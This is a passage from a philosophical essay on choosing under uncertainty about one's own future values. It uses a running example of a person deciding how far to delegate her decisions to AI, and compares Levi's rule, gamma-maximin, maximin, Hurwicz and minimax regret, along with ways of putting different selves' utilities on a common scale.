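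| Spanned by p1 and p2 | Limit, permit | 45, 47, 35 | Limit | Limit |
| Spanned by p1, p2 and p3 | All three | 45, 37, 15 | Refuse | Refuse |

If the set contains every weighted average of p1 and p2, limiting scores at least 47 under every function in the set and always beats refusing. Permitting is best under averages that give p1 more than about 55% of the weight. Levi's first step therefore leaves limiting and permitting, and the second step selects limiting because its worst outcome is 30, while permitting's is 0. Maximin without probabilities would still select refusing, although refusing does worse than limiting under every function in her set.

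Adding p3 makes refusing E-admissible. Refusing also has the best worst outcome, so she refuses under Levi's rule. She also refuses under gamma-maximin, because the lowest expected value of limiting is now 37.

So she delegates less as her imprecision widens, but only because the added functions are pessimistic and both rules give weight to the low end. Adding a function with a credence of 0.9 in u1, under which she embraces delegation, would change neither of the last two verdicts.

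These verdicts also depend on exactly where the set ends. A fifth of the way from p2 to p3, where her credences are 0.18, 0.26 and 0.56, limiting falls to 45. If her set extends any further towards p3, both rules switch from limiting to refusing. A rise in her highest credence in turning against delegation from 0.5 to just over 0.56 is therefore enough to change the verdict.

*Should you go with your best guess?* concedes that the boundaries of a set of credences are partly arbitrary, but argues that a set is still less arbitrary than a single number. That may be true of the chooser's beliefs, but her decision can depend as much on where a boundary is placed as it would have depended on an exact credence.

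### Neophobia

In *Neophobia* (2015), Jessica Collins applies Levi's theory to Paul's puzzle. Collins doubts that the fine-graining response is adequate, since decision theory should leave room for rational neophobia, a reluctance to try something because it is new.

Suppose a diner values her usual dish at 5 and thinks durian is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 to her. The two have the same expected utility, so a small discount on the durian should make her choose it. If she still orders her usual dish, she may have no idea how much she would value durian and not want to find out by ordering it. A defender of expected utility can instead say that she is more pessimistic than she admits or that she dislikes novelty as such.

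Collins suggests that a theory like Levi's, which allows utilities to be indeterminate, might make sense of the diner's choice. She would have a set of unweighted utility functions. Durian is best on some of them and her usual dish is best on others, so both are E-admissible. If she then compares the two options by their worst outcomes, she orders the usual dish.

Levi used indeterminate utilities for conflicts of value and for puzzles about risk aversion such as the Allais problem. In that problem, people first choose between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. No single utility function supports both preferences.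 If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning five million has a utility of 100, the first preference requires the utility of a million to be above about 91, and the second requires it to be below that.

Suppose instead that the value of a million is indeterminate between 85 and 95. Every option is then E-admissible. In the first choice, the certain million has the better worst outcome, so she takes it. In the second, both options can leave her with nothing, so security doesn't decide between them and she is free to choose the five million. Collins proposes that a similar approach might work for outcomes whose value nobody can know beforehand.

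To apply this to delegation, we can treat u1, u2 and u3 as an unweighted set. Permitting is best under u1, limiting under u2 and refusing under u3, so all three options are E-admissible. Their lowest scores are 0, 30 and 45 respectively, so she refuses. She would also refuse with the widest credal set, but here she needs no credences about what she will come to value. She does have to compare scores under different utility functions, which makes sense only if the functions share a common scale.

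Steele and Stefánsson criticize Collins, as well as Dougherty and colleagues, on the grounds that imprecise probabilities are too ordinary to explain transformative choices. This objection matters less if the aim is to show that refusing can be rational, because an ordinary kind of ignorance could make it rational to avoid many kinds of new things, including transformative ones.

A more serious difficulty is that the familiar option may not stay familiar. In the running example, refusing scores 45 whatever happens, so it looks very safe. But suppose that if she refused and came to have the values in u1, she would long for what she had turned down, and refusing would be worth only 25 to her. The expected utility of refusing would then be 33 under p1, 41 under p2 and 43 under p3. If the set is spanned by all three, limiting has both the best worst outcome (30) and the highest minimum expected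 utility (37), so both rules would recommend it. A neophobic person has good reason to refuse delegation only if her life without it would stay much as it is, which is doubtful if everyone around her is delegating.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise credences. He offers a pair of bets on a single proposition. In the delegator's case, the proposition can be that she will turn against delegation, and her credence in it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If she turns against delegation, bet A costs her $10 and bet B pays her $15. If she doesn't, bet A pays her $15 and bet B costs her $10.

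She knows that someone will offer her bet A and then, immediately afterwards, bet B. Her opinions won't change in between, and she cares only about money here. The expected gains in dollars are as follows.

| Bets accepted | Credence 0.2 | Credence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | −5 |
| B only | −5 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

Taking both bets guarantees her $5, so it would be irrational to reject both. A person with an exact credence would never do this, because bet A is worth taking if the credence is below 0.6 and bet B is worth taking if it is above 0.4. But if her credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet is worth taking on some of her probability functions and not worth taking on others. If she may reject any bet of this kind, she may reject A and then reject B.

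Elga considers several ways to prevent this. In one, the chooser evaluates every bet at the midpoint of her range. Someone with a range of 10% to 80% would then have to value a ticket that pays $100 at exactly $45. But evidence too poor to support an exact credence also seems too poor to support an exact price. Averaging p1, p2 and p3 equally, which favoured limiting, has the same weakness when the evidence doesn't support equal weights.

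She could also narrow her credences after rejecting bet A so that she then has to accept bet B. Elga replies that her evidence about the proposition hasn't changed. He compares narrowing her credences in this way to becoming more confident of rain because one has put on a poncho.

Or she could follow a plan to accept B if she rejects A. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one case Sally has just rejected A, and in another nobody ever offered it to her. Accepting or rejecting B has the same consequences in both cases, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept it in one but not the other. He makes the same objection to a rule that allows her to reject either bet but forbids rejecting both.

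### Replies to Elga

Levi accepted that rejecting both bets can be rational. He thought that a person with several permissible probability functions need not use the same one for both choices, and that requiring this would make probability judgments too rigid. Elga finds Levi's view implausible but says he has no further argument against it.

Sarah Moss defends a similar view in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015) by comparing imprecise credences to conflicting values. Someone torn between two values can act on one of them and still be torn. Moss thinks a person with imprecise credences can likewise act on one probability function in her set, then later change her mind and act on another. This naturally describes someone who turns down both bets in different moods. The view is less reassuring about delegation, because if the delegator acts on p1 for one afternoon and permits, she may have no chance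 to act on p3 later.

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler questions whether Elga has shown that his principle about sequences of choices favours exact credences. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that one rule for imprecise credences, gamma-maximin, satisfies the principle if the chooser looks ahead. Each of his two bets, A and B, has a minimum expected gain of −$5, so she would reject either one if it were offered alone. But she can foresee that if she accepts A, she will also accept B, because holding both guarantees her $5, and that if she rejects A, she will also reject B and gain nothing. She therefore accepts both.

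The same reasoning works for Levi's rule when the second step compares worst outcomes. But it doesn't specifically favour caution, because a chooser who compared best possible outcomes at the second step would also take at least one of the bets. The two bets give her a reason to have some definite second step, but not a reason to prefer any particular one.

One drawback of gamma-maximin is that it can require a chooser to pay to avoid information. Suppose the delegator can bet on a fair coin, winning $15 on heads and losing $10 on tails. The bet has an expected gain of $2.50, so she wants to take it. Before she bets, an oracle offers to tell her whether the coin matches her future, meaning that it lands heads and she turns against delegation, or it lands tails and she doesn't. If she hears that it matches, her credence in heads becomes her credence in turning against delegation, which ranges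 from 0.2 to 0.8. If she hears that it doesn't match, her credence in heads becomes her credence in not turning against delegation, which has the same range. Either way, the bet's minimum expected gain is now −$5, so she rejects it. Since she can foresee this, she would pay up to $2.50 not to hear the answer. She would do the same under Levi's rule with a cautious second step.

This is awkward for someone whose main problem is a lack of evidence. Most surveys don't widen credences in this way, so she wouldn't necessarily avoid a survey of people who have delegated broadly. But she can't assume that she will always welcome new evidence if she follows a cautious rule.

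### Choosing among the options that remain

With the set spanned by p1, p2 and p3, maximality doesn't exclude any of the three options. Critics of the rule expect this to be typical, because they think that once a person admits to serious ignorance about the probabilities, nearly every option will come out best under some function in the set. Even if permitting were worth one point more under every candidate, neither permitting nor limiting would beat the other under every function in the set.

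*Should you go with your best guess?* accepts that maximality permits a very wide range of actions when beliefs are severely indeterminate. It defends the rule by suggesting that the fault may lie with impartial consequentialism, which asks people to judge their actions by the effects on everyone's welfare into the far future. The delegator can't use this defence, because she is asking only how her own life will go.

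The essay's other suggestion is more useful to her. When expected value leaves several options open, a person can choose among them on other grounds, such as moral constraints. For example, if she lets her present values decide, she will limit, because limiting scores 60 under u2, while permitting scores 50 and refusing scores 45. If she compares worst outcomes, she will refuse, and if she compares best outcomes, she will permit. Imprecision therefore gives her a reason to refuse only in combination with a cautious second step, which needs its own justification.

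One justification is that she may know more later. If she refuses or limits now, she can reconsider when other people have lived with broad delegation for longer and her credal set may have narrowed, but she probably can't go back if she permits. This is a good reason to be wary of permitting, but it doesn't favour refusing over limiting unless limiting would also change her in ways she couldn't undo.

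Another is that caution is simply her attitude to risk. Levi's theory allows this, since it leaves the second step to the chooser's value judgments. But delegation could also change her attitude to risk. She might become bolder after years in which an AI handled her mistakes, or more anxious after years without practice at making decisions. If she relies on her present caution to decide, she again gives her present self priority over the people she may become, and she needs a reason for that too.

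Levi's rule also lets an option she turns down change her choice among the others, an oddity that should make her hesitate to rely on it. Suppose that limiting isn't available and that her set is spanned by p1 and p2. Refusing and permitting are both E-admissible, and she refuses because its worst outcome is better. Now suppose someone offers a third arrangement worth 80 under u1, 100 under u2 and −1 under u3. Its expected utility is 67.8 under p1 and 45.5 under p2, so it beats refusing under every credence function in the set, and refusing is no longer E-admissible. Permitting still is, since its expected utility is 70 under p1, and its worst outcome of 0 is better than the new arrangement's −1. She therefore switches from refusing to permitting broad delegation, although she turns the new offer down. Under gamma-maximin she would take the new arrangement.

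## What does maximin recommend when it is the chooser's values that are uncertain?

A chooser who trusts none of her credences about her future values can use maximin, which ignores them and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin usually compares outcomes across states of the world, but the delegator applies it across her candidate utility functions. The security levels, or worst-case utilities, are 45 for refusing, 30 for limiting and 0 for permitting, so she refuses.

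Limiting and permitting both score lowest under u3, in which she turns against delegation, and their other scores don't affect the verdict. She would refuse even if permitting were worth 1,000 under u1. But if limited delegation could never turn her against AI, u3 would be possible only after broad delegation. The worst outcome of limiting would then be 60, and she would limit. So although she needs no probabilities, she still has to decide which changes in her values each option could cause.

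### When the worst case is a way of valuing

The delegator's worst case can come true without anything going wrong in the world, unlike a dam break, which everyone downstream agrees is bad. AI systems might manage her savings and her career equally well whether she ends up with u1 or u3, and she might live through exactly the same days. She would still score that life at 100 with one set of values and at 0 with the other. Ordinary precautions such as backups and better supervision make failures less likely, but they don't help someone who has come to hate not deciding for herself.

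It is also unclear whether refusing is the safe choice. Refusing is the worst of the three options by her present values, yet under maximin she accepts it to protect a person she may never become. The rule also needs a common scale for comparing outcomes across the different values she might hold.

Economists and engineers have for some time judged options by their worst case across several possible utility functions. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) describes Hannah, who wavers between two sets of preferences over price, style and colour. If nobody knows how likely each set is, the method scores each option by the lower of its two utilities. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015) describe a person who is unsure how to value a gamble. For each of her possible utility functions, she works out the sure sum that would be as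 good as the gamble, and she values the gamble at the lowest of these sums.

*Caution and Reference Effects* (2024) shows that this kind of caution makes people hold on to what they already own. Suppose someone doesn't know whether a mug is worth $4 or $8 to her. If she is cautious, she will pay at most $4 for it, but once she owns it she won't sell it for less than $8.

The delegator could be cautious in this way by judging each option by how much it might worsen her current position. If she makes her own decisions today, she could lose 15 points by limiting and 45 by permitting, so she changes nothing. If she had already delegated nearly everything, she could lose 55 points by taking all her decisions back and 30 by moving to limited delegation, so she would again change nothing. Caution about changes therefore favours whatever arrangement she already has, while maximin over total scores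 favours refusing in both cases.

### A chooser who is pessimistic about her future preferences

In *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007) formally model someone who knows that her picture of the future is missing details. In the extreme case, she foresees only that "something happens". Steele and Stefánsson added a column to such a person's decision table for whatever she has not thought of. Epstein and colleagues instead argue that she can't settle on one probability for each way she might later rank her options, because what she does foresee is compatible with many rankings.

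She chooses in two stages. First she chooses a menu, which is a set of options to keep open, and later she picks one option from it. In their first model, she expects to learn her preferences in between. The states of the model are her possible future preferences, each represented by a utility function u, and she has a set Π of probability functions over them. She values a menu x at

W(x) = min over π in Π of Σ π(u) × (max over b in x of u(b))

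where the sum runs over the possible utility functions. Under each function she assumes that she will pick the best option on the menu. She averages these best scores using each probability function in Π, then takes the lowest average.

For a menu with only one option, this rule is the same as gamma-maximin, so if Π is the set spanned by p1, p2 and p3, the best single option is again refusing, which scores 45. If she keeps all three options open and learns her values before choosing, she will permit under u1, limit under u2 and refuse under u3, scoring 100, 60 and 45. These scores average 81 under p1, 60.5 under p2 and 52 under p3. The full menu's value is the lowest of these averages, 52, so she would sacrifice as much as 7 points to avoid committing herself to refusal.

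Someone who would rather keep two options open than be committed to either one must think that she might come to prefer each of them. The economist David Kreps first used this desire for flexibility as evidence of how people see the future. It is evidence of uncertainty about future preferences but not of pessimism, since someone with a single exact probability function can want flexibility too.

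Her pessimism shows in her attitude to coin tosses. Suppose one arrangement is worth 100 if she turns against delegation and 0 if she doesn't, and another is worth 0 and 100 in the same cases. Her credence in turning against it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so the lowest expected value of each arrangement is 20. If a coin toss decides between them after her values have settled, her expected value is 50 whether or not she has turned against delegation. She therefore prefers the toss to both arrangements, which nobody with a single probability function would do. The toss has to come after her values settle, because a toss today would leave her with an arrangement that she values at 20. Epstein and colleagues compare her to someone playing against a malevolent nature, which can spoil whichever arrangement she holds but can't spoil both at once.

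In the second model, she expects to remain partly ignorant of her preferences even when she makes her final choice. She will learn only that her utility function belongs to some set, without knowing how likely any member is, and she will judge each option by its lowest score under any function in that set. If all she ever learns is that her function is u1, u2 or u3, then each option is worth its security level, and she is following maximin over utility functions. Keeping all three options open is then worth 45, the same as refusing outright. An observer could tell her apart from someone who expects to know her own values by the final choice, because only she would want to be able to toss a coin at that point. Each of the two arrangements has a security level of 0, but a toss between them has an expected score of 50 under every function.

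The theorems show that a person's choices satisfy certain conditions exactly when one of these formulas describes them. Pessimism about one's own future preferences is therefore coherent and, in principle, observable. The theorems do not show that anyone ought to be pessimistic, because the conditions for the first model already include a preference for hedging. They require that if one menu is at least as good as another, a late toss between them is at least as good as the second menu.

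Other conditions fit value change less well. In the first model, the chooser is certain which outcome will be the worst and how bad it will be, and in the second she is also certain about the best. Epstein and colleagues admit that these assumptions are "excess baggage". For the delegator, making them means assuming part of the common scale that she needs. The first model's conditions also don't determine a unique set Π, so an observer couldn't infer her exact beliefs from her choices.

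In both models, adding options to a menu never makes it worse. But someone who fears becoming an enthusiast for AI might want to remove broad delegation from her later self's options. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) allows for a preference for commitment, although its chooser is unsure about a fact rather than her tastes.

The main difficulty in applying either model is that both assume the chooser learns about her preferences between her two decisions, whatever she does. The delegator's values may change because of the option she takes. If she refuses and waits, she may never find out whether she would have loved delegation, and if she permits it, she may find out only when she can no longer go back. She can gain the 7 points for flexibility only if she can learn her future values without committing herself. Limited delegation might allow this, but in the example it scores 30 under u3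 even though she can revoke it.

### Harsanyi's plane

Maximin was the leading rule for choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. It lost that position when theorists noticed what it implies in ordinary cases, according to *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975), a critique of John Rawls's account of justice.

Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is dull, badly paid and in New York, and the other is interesting, well paid and in Chicago, but she would have to fly there. The worst outcome of taking the New York job is having a dull job, and the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash. Under maximin she must take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much she prefers the other job. For the same reason she could never cross a street, or get married, since a marriage might end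 in disaster. Harsanyi thinks it is extremely irrational to base a choice entirely on a very unlikely misfortune.

The objection also applies to uncertainty about values. Suppose the delegator were 99.9% sure that she would embrace delegation and saw a 0.1% chance that she would turn against it. Permitting would have an expected utility of 99.9, but under maximin she would still refuse and get 45.

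Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If someone offers you a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if he loses, you would be foolish to take neither bet, and your choice shows whether you treat his chance of winning as at least one half or at most one half. Similarly, he says, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one. In the delegation example, refusing has the highest expected utility whenever the probability of u3 is at least 0.625, so she doesn't need to be nearly certain of u3 to refuse. But under maximin she would refuse however high the other scores were, and only near-certainty about u3 could justify that.

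Harsanyi's reply to Rawls on fairness also applies to possible selves. Rawls thought that people choosing the rules of a society behind a veil of ignorance could best justify their choice to their descendants if they used maximin. He answers that everyone except the worst-off could complain that their ancestors had given the worst-off too much priority. Similarly, a woman who would have flourished under delegation could complain that her younger self gave up 55 points to protect someone she did not become.

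One response is that the objection assumes usable probabilities. The New Yorker knows that crashes are rare, but the delegator can't dismiss turning against delegation as a remote outcome if she has no idea how likely it is. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, makes this reply to economists who say that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. He grants that people's choices imply probabilities, but argues that this doesn't show the probabilities are worth acting on, since the choices his two Labradors make when they react to cars and strangers imply probabilities too.

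I don't think this reply rescues maximin for the delegator as described, because she isn't completely ignorant.

 

Her credence that she will turn against delegation lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and Sunstein himself thinks people can usually give such a range. Maximin ignores that range, so it recommends refusing even with the narrower set spanned by p1 and p2, where limiting always does better.

Sunstein suggests that even without probabilities, a person can ask how much worse the worst case is and what she gives up by avoiding it. Refusing instead of limiting gains the delegator 15 points under u3 but loses her 25 under u1 and 15 under u2. Refusing instead of permitting gains her 45 under u3 but loses her 55 under u1 and only 5 under u2. She gives up a lot by being cautious in both comparisons, whereas Rawls reserved maximin for special circumstances in which, among other things, people care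 little about what they give up.

Uncertainty about values also adds a kind of worst case that is absent from the plane example, a self who is miserable whatever happens. Suppose the delegator might become so gloomy that she would put refusing at −30, limiting at −29 and permitting at −28. These are now the worst scores for all three options, so maximin recommends permitting broad delegation, by a margin of one point. Puppe and Schlag (2006) examine the objection that maximin depends on the state with the lowest payoffs however low they are. They show that the standard axioms for maximin single it out only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If one state is always worse than the others, a chooser can ignore it without violating the axioms. The delegator could therefore ignore her gloomy self, but she would have to justify doing so to someone whose interests are also at stake.

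A long list of possible selves is a problem for maximin even if none of them is gloomy, because each added self can lower an option's security level but never raise it. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) notes that worst-case decisions can be too conservative when the set of utility functions is large, and proposes a way to shrink the set.

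### Giving the best case some weight

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a milder rule for people whose evidence is too thin for probabilities. The chooser gives weight a to an option's best outcome and weight 1 − a to its worst. The delegator's scores are:

- Refuse: 45
- Limit: 70a + 30(1 − a) = 30 + 40a
- Permit: 100a

She refuses if the weight a is below 0.375, limits if it is between 0.375 and 0.5, and permits if it is above 0.5. Maximin is the special case in which a is 0. Because a isn't a probability, she can't use evidence about her future values to decide what it should be.

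The rule ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains how this follows from conditions that look harmless. One is that it shouldn't matter which state yields which score. Another is that it shouldn't matter if a state is split into two with the same scores.

An option that scores 30 in one state and 70 in another is as good as an option that scores 70 and 30. If we split the second state in two, the options become (30, 70, 70) and (70, 30, 30), and they must still be equally good. Since order doesn't matter, (30, 70, 70) is as good as (30, 30, 70). Limiting scores 30, 60 and 70, which puts it between these two, so it must be as good as both, and its middle score makes no difference.

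That middle score, like the middle score of permitting, comes from u2, the values she has today. A delegator who follows the Hurwicz rule therefore ranks the two kinds of delegation without regard to her present values, which is hard to accept when the question is whether to change those values.

*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) shows that this problem is hard to escape. An option seems obviously better than another if it is better in one state and no worse in the others, as (30, 70, 70) is compared with (30, 30, 70). Gustafsson proves that no rule can satisfy both this principle and the two harmless-looking conditions if its rankings are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule both violate the principle. Under maximin, an arrangement worth 90, 90 and 45 is no better than refusing.

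The delegator could instead give each candidate an equal probability. Limiting would then score about 53, permitting 50 and refusing 45, so she would limit. But the result depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. If she distinguishes two ways of embracing delegation, permitting comes first with 62.5. If she instead distinguishes three ways of turning against it, refusing comes first, with 45 against 44 for limiting. She has no obvious way to count such possibilities, so maximin has the advantage of not requiring her to.

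If she has a best guess but doesn't fully trust it, she can combine it with the worst case. Kopylov (2009), in *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion*, studies people who put off decisions because they don't know what they will believe, and so what they will prefer, once they learn more. When they have to choose now, they give some weight to the least favourable probabilities they consider possible and the rest to their best guess. If they rule no probabilities out, the least favourable case is the worst outcome. A delegator whose best guess is p1 then permits if the weight on the worst outcome is below 0.25, limits if it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and refuses if it is above 0.5. Unlike the Hurwicz rule, this rule takes her present values into account, because the best guess averages over all three functions.

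Kopylov cites a 1964 experiment that found an average weight of 0.768 on the least favourable case, which would be high enough to make her refuse. Later experiments had mixed results, and she can't learn from any of this how cautious she should be.

### Minimax regret

Another way to soften maximin is to compare each outcome with what the chooser could have had. Under minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, an option's regret under a utility function is the gap between its score and the best score available under that function. The chooser picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) considers both maximin and minimax regret for recommender systems when users' utility functions are unknown, and notes that many people expect minimax regret to be less conservative. Minimax regret is less conservative than maximin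 in the delegation example.

| Option | Regret under u1 | Regret under u2 | Regret under u3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 55 | 15 | 0 | 55 |
| Limit | 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Permit | 0 | 10 | 45 | 45 |

Under minimax regret, she limits delegation. Refusing comes last because she would miss so much if she came to embrace delegation, and the rule counts a missed gain the same as a loss. Regret here is only a difference between scores. A person who refuses may never suspect what she missed or feel any regret. The gloomy self reversed maximin's verdict but doesn't change the verdict here, because her scores for the three options differ by at most 2 points.

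A different weakness of the rule is that its recommendation depends on which options are available. Suppose a community that has given up AI for good offers the delegator a place. Joining would be worth 95 to her under u3, where she turns against delegation, but only 10 under u1 or u2. The best available score under u3 rises from 45 to 95, so each original option's regret under u3 rises by 50.

| Option | Regret under u1 | Regret under u2 | Regret under u3 | Largest regret |
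|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 55 | 15 | 50 | 55 |
| Limit | 30 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Permit | 0 | 10 | 95 | 95 |
| Join the community | 90 | 50 | 0 | 90 |

The offer changes her choice from limiting to refusing, even though she turns it down. Levi's rule had a similar fault. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule don't, because an option's best and worst scores stay the same whatever else is on offer. But if a is between about 0.44 and 0.67, a follower of the Hurwicz rule would join the community, even though joining scores only 10 by her present values.

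A defender of minimax regret can say that what a person misses out on depends on what she could have had. But the offer gives the delegator no new information about refusing or limiting, or about which values she will end up with. She would also have to decide which missed chances count. Suppose the community fills its last place the day before she decides. She will refuse if she still counts the offer and limit if she doesn't.

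## Does the answer depend on how the values of different possible selves are scaled?

Under maximin the delegator refuses, because limiting could leave her at 30 and permitting at 0, while refusing never scores below 45. The 30 and the 0 are scores under u3, where she has turned against delegation, but she could also come to embrace delegation and judge her refusal by those values. To prefer refusing, she has to believe that an enthusiast who goes without AI is better off than an opponent who has to live with a little of it, each judged by her own values. The example has so far assumed this by putting all the scores on a common scale.

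The gamble method can't supply that scale, because it fixes only the order and relative spacing of each self's scores. Under u3, the scores 45, 30 and 0 represent the same preferences as 95, 80 and 50, which have a different zero, or 90, 60 and 0, which have a different unit. Anyone who compares selves has to pick one set of numbers for each.

### How much turns on the scale

Moving one self's scores up or down is enough to produce any of the three verdicts.

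| Change to the scores | Worst score: refuse | Worst score: limit | Worst score: permit | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 30 | 0 | Refuse |
| All u2 scores 60 lower | −15 | 0 | −10 | Limit |
| All u1 scores 110 lower | −65 | −40 | −10 | Permit |

In every row, each self ranks the options as before and would accept the same gambles. Under maximin, the self with the lowest scores decides, and u3 decides in the original table only because her invented scores are the lowest. Raising all her scores by just over 15 points would be enough to make the delegator limit.

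Expected utility and minimax regret are less sensitive to scaling. Adding the same number of points to every score under u3 raises the expected utility of all three options equally, because the delegator's credences are the same whichever option she takes. It doesn't affect regret, which compares options under one function at a time. Both rules do depend on the unit, though. If a point under u3 is worth k points under the other two functions, minimax regret switches from limiting to refusing once k passes about 3.7. Expected utility with credences p1 switches from permitting to limiting at about 2.7, and to refusing above 6.

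Weighted averages of present and future selves' values have the same weakness. Aneri is choosing between joining the police and a conservation job. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5, but as a police officer she would value the police job at 10. Pettigrew calculates that she should join the police if her present self gets less than five-sevenths of the weight. If the correct figure were 6 instead of 10, the cut-off would fall to one-third.

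### Comparing selves by imagining them

Pettigrew treats utilities as real states of mind, so he thinks there is a fact about how strongly each self wants something. We can judge that strength by how disappointed people are when they don't get what they want, how keenly they hope for it, and what they will risk to get it. He quotes Harsanyi's example of a person who risked his life to escape a despotic government that had shut him out of higher education. Taking that risk is good evidence that the person valued a degree very highly.

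The risk he took is good evidence of how much he valued a degree relative to his safety. Someone else might take the same risk because he valued his life less. The risks a self accepts show only how strongly it holds some values relative to its others, so even if there is a fact about which of two selves cares more, their choices about risk won't show it.

Harsanyi's solution relied on empathy. Suppose Aneri knows two friends, Ben and Camille, very well. She can ask whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another, and compare gambles over these combinations of person and outcome. If her rankings match Ben's whenever she considers only Ben's outcomes, and Camille's whenever she considers only Camille's, then her utilities for the combinations put both friends' utilities on one scale. The delegator would ask whether she would rather be an enthusiast without AI or an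 opponent with some.

Pettigrew grants that people may, on average, empathise more easily with their own future selves than with other people. But the hard cases are those in which the future self is most alien, and he doubts that he could compare losing his job now with his child losing a job later, as seen by the parent he might become. Paul's distinction between two kinds of empathy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the difficulty. A person can project her current self into a future situation, but this comparison requires her to take up the future self's own perspective, and Paul thinks a childless person can't do that for the parent she might become. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, defend Harsanyi's idea against the charge that it makes no sense, but conclude that it isn't a promising basis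 for comparing people's well-being.

### The zero-one rule

A more mechanical approach is to find two points where the selves' scales match, though Villiger thinks different people's scales lack these two points. Scales match where an outcome for one self is exactly as good as an outcome for the other. Two matches at different levels of value are enough to give both scales the same zero and unit.

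The zero-one rule takes each self's worst and best outcomes as the matching points and scores them 0 and 1. One might defend this as part of what utility means, on the grounds that the worst thing for me must be as bad for me as the worst thing for you is for you. If the delegator applies the rule to her three options, she gets these scores:

| Option | u1 | u2 | u3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
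| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.45 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Permit | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin now recommends limiting, and this hardly depends on the invented numbers. On this scale, any option that some self ranks last has a minimum score of 0, so maximin picks an option that no self ranks last, if there is one. Refusing is last under u1 and u2, permitting is last under u3, and limiting is last under none of them.

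Maximizing expected utility still means permitting under p1, limiting under p2 and refusing under p3. But with the credal set spanned by p1, p2 and p3, gamma-maximin and Levi's rule with its cautious second step both switch from refusing to limiting, because limiting now has the highest minimum expected score, at 0.61, compared with 0.2 for refusing and 0.13 for permitting.

Under this rule, the gloomy self's very low scores also no longer make maximin recommend permitting. Her scores become 0 for refusing, 0.5 for limiting and 1 for permitting, and the delegator still limits. The drawback is that a self who barely cares which option she gets now counts as much as one who cares enormously.

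The rule is also unstable when applied to a short list of options. Suppose the community that has given up AI offers the delegator a place, worth 95 under u3 and 10 under u1 and u2. The new option widens every self's range, and the lowest scores become 0.39 for refusing, 0.32 for limiting, and 0 for both permitting and joining. As under minimax regret, adding an option she does not choose changes her choice to refusing.

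A defender could apply the rule to every outcome a self can conceive of, instead of only those on offer. Pettigrew objects to this version. He imagines Michael, who keeps thinking up more horrifying ways for a life to go. Each new horror takes the score of 0 and raises the scores of everything above it, so a lemon ice cream becomes worth more to Michael only because he has imagined a worse torture. Kimmy imagines ever more wonderful lives, and her ice cream loses value. People who suffer a calamity do often report later that they are about as well off as before, perhaps because they have seen how much worse things can get. Pettigrew replies that this may explain how people fill in the scale when asked, but it doesn't show that they value their situation more than they otherwise would.

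### Fixed points and fixed intervals

Jacob Ross proposed different matching points for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Theories that differ on how bad it is to violate various rights may still agree about outcomes in which nobody's rights are violated. Two such outcomes are enough to put the theories on a common scale, provided the theories don't rank them as equal.

Pettigrew shows why Aneri can't use two ice cream flavours as fixed points for comparing her values before and after she joins the police, although the approach looks promising because people keep many of their tastes. She may come to care more about conformity, but presumably she still prefers chocolate to vanilla by as much as before. Suppose that she cares only about her job and her ice cream, and that with chocolate she now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she thinks the two jobs equally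 likely, eating chocolate is worth 4 to her. Once she is a police officer, she values police work with chocolate at 10, and she is certain that this is her job, so eating chocolate is worth 10. The figure rises because she places more value on the life in which she eats chocolate, even though she likes chocolate no more than she did.

Complete descriptions of outcomes don't help, because each one specifies her job, and she now values every job differently. The delegator has the same problem, because a complete outcome specifies who makes her decisions, and her possible selves disagree about that.

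The difference the ice cream makes may stay the same. If swapping vanilla for chocolate adds one point to Aneri's life both before and after she joins the police, that fixed interval sets the unit but leaves the zero open. The unit is sometimes enough to rank the options. If two people choose together by a weighted average of their utilities, adding a constant to one person's scores shifts every option's average by the same amount, so the ranking can't change.

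Pettigrew points out that this stops working when different choices produce different selves, because the constant may then apply to one option and not to another. The delegator avoids this problem only if her credences are the same whichever option she takes. More realistically, her credence in u3 might be 0.5 if she permits and 0.2 if she limits. Adding 50 points to the u3 scores would then raise the expected score of permitting by 25 and that of limiting by only 10. The unit alone is never enough for maximin, as the reversals in the first table show.

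### Matching intervals

Pettigrew's preferred answer is the matching intervals solution. A person compares how much her valuation of one outcome changes over time with the gap between two outcomes as she values them at a single time. If U0 is her present utility function and U1 a later one, she looks for outcomes a and b such that

U0(a) − U0(b) = U0(b) − U1(b)

She already knows U0, so this gives her U1(b). A second match, for a different outcome, gives her another value of U1, and the two values fix the zero and unit of U1's scale.

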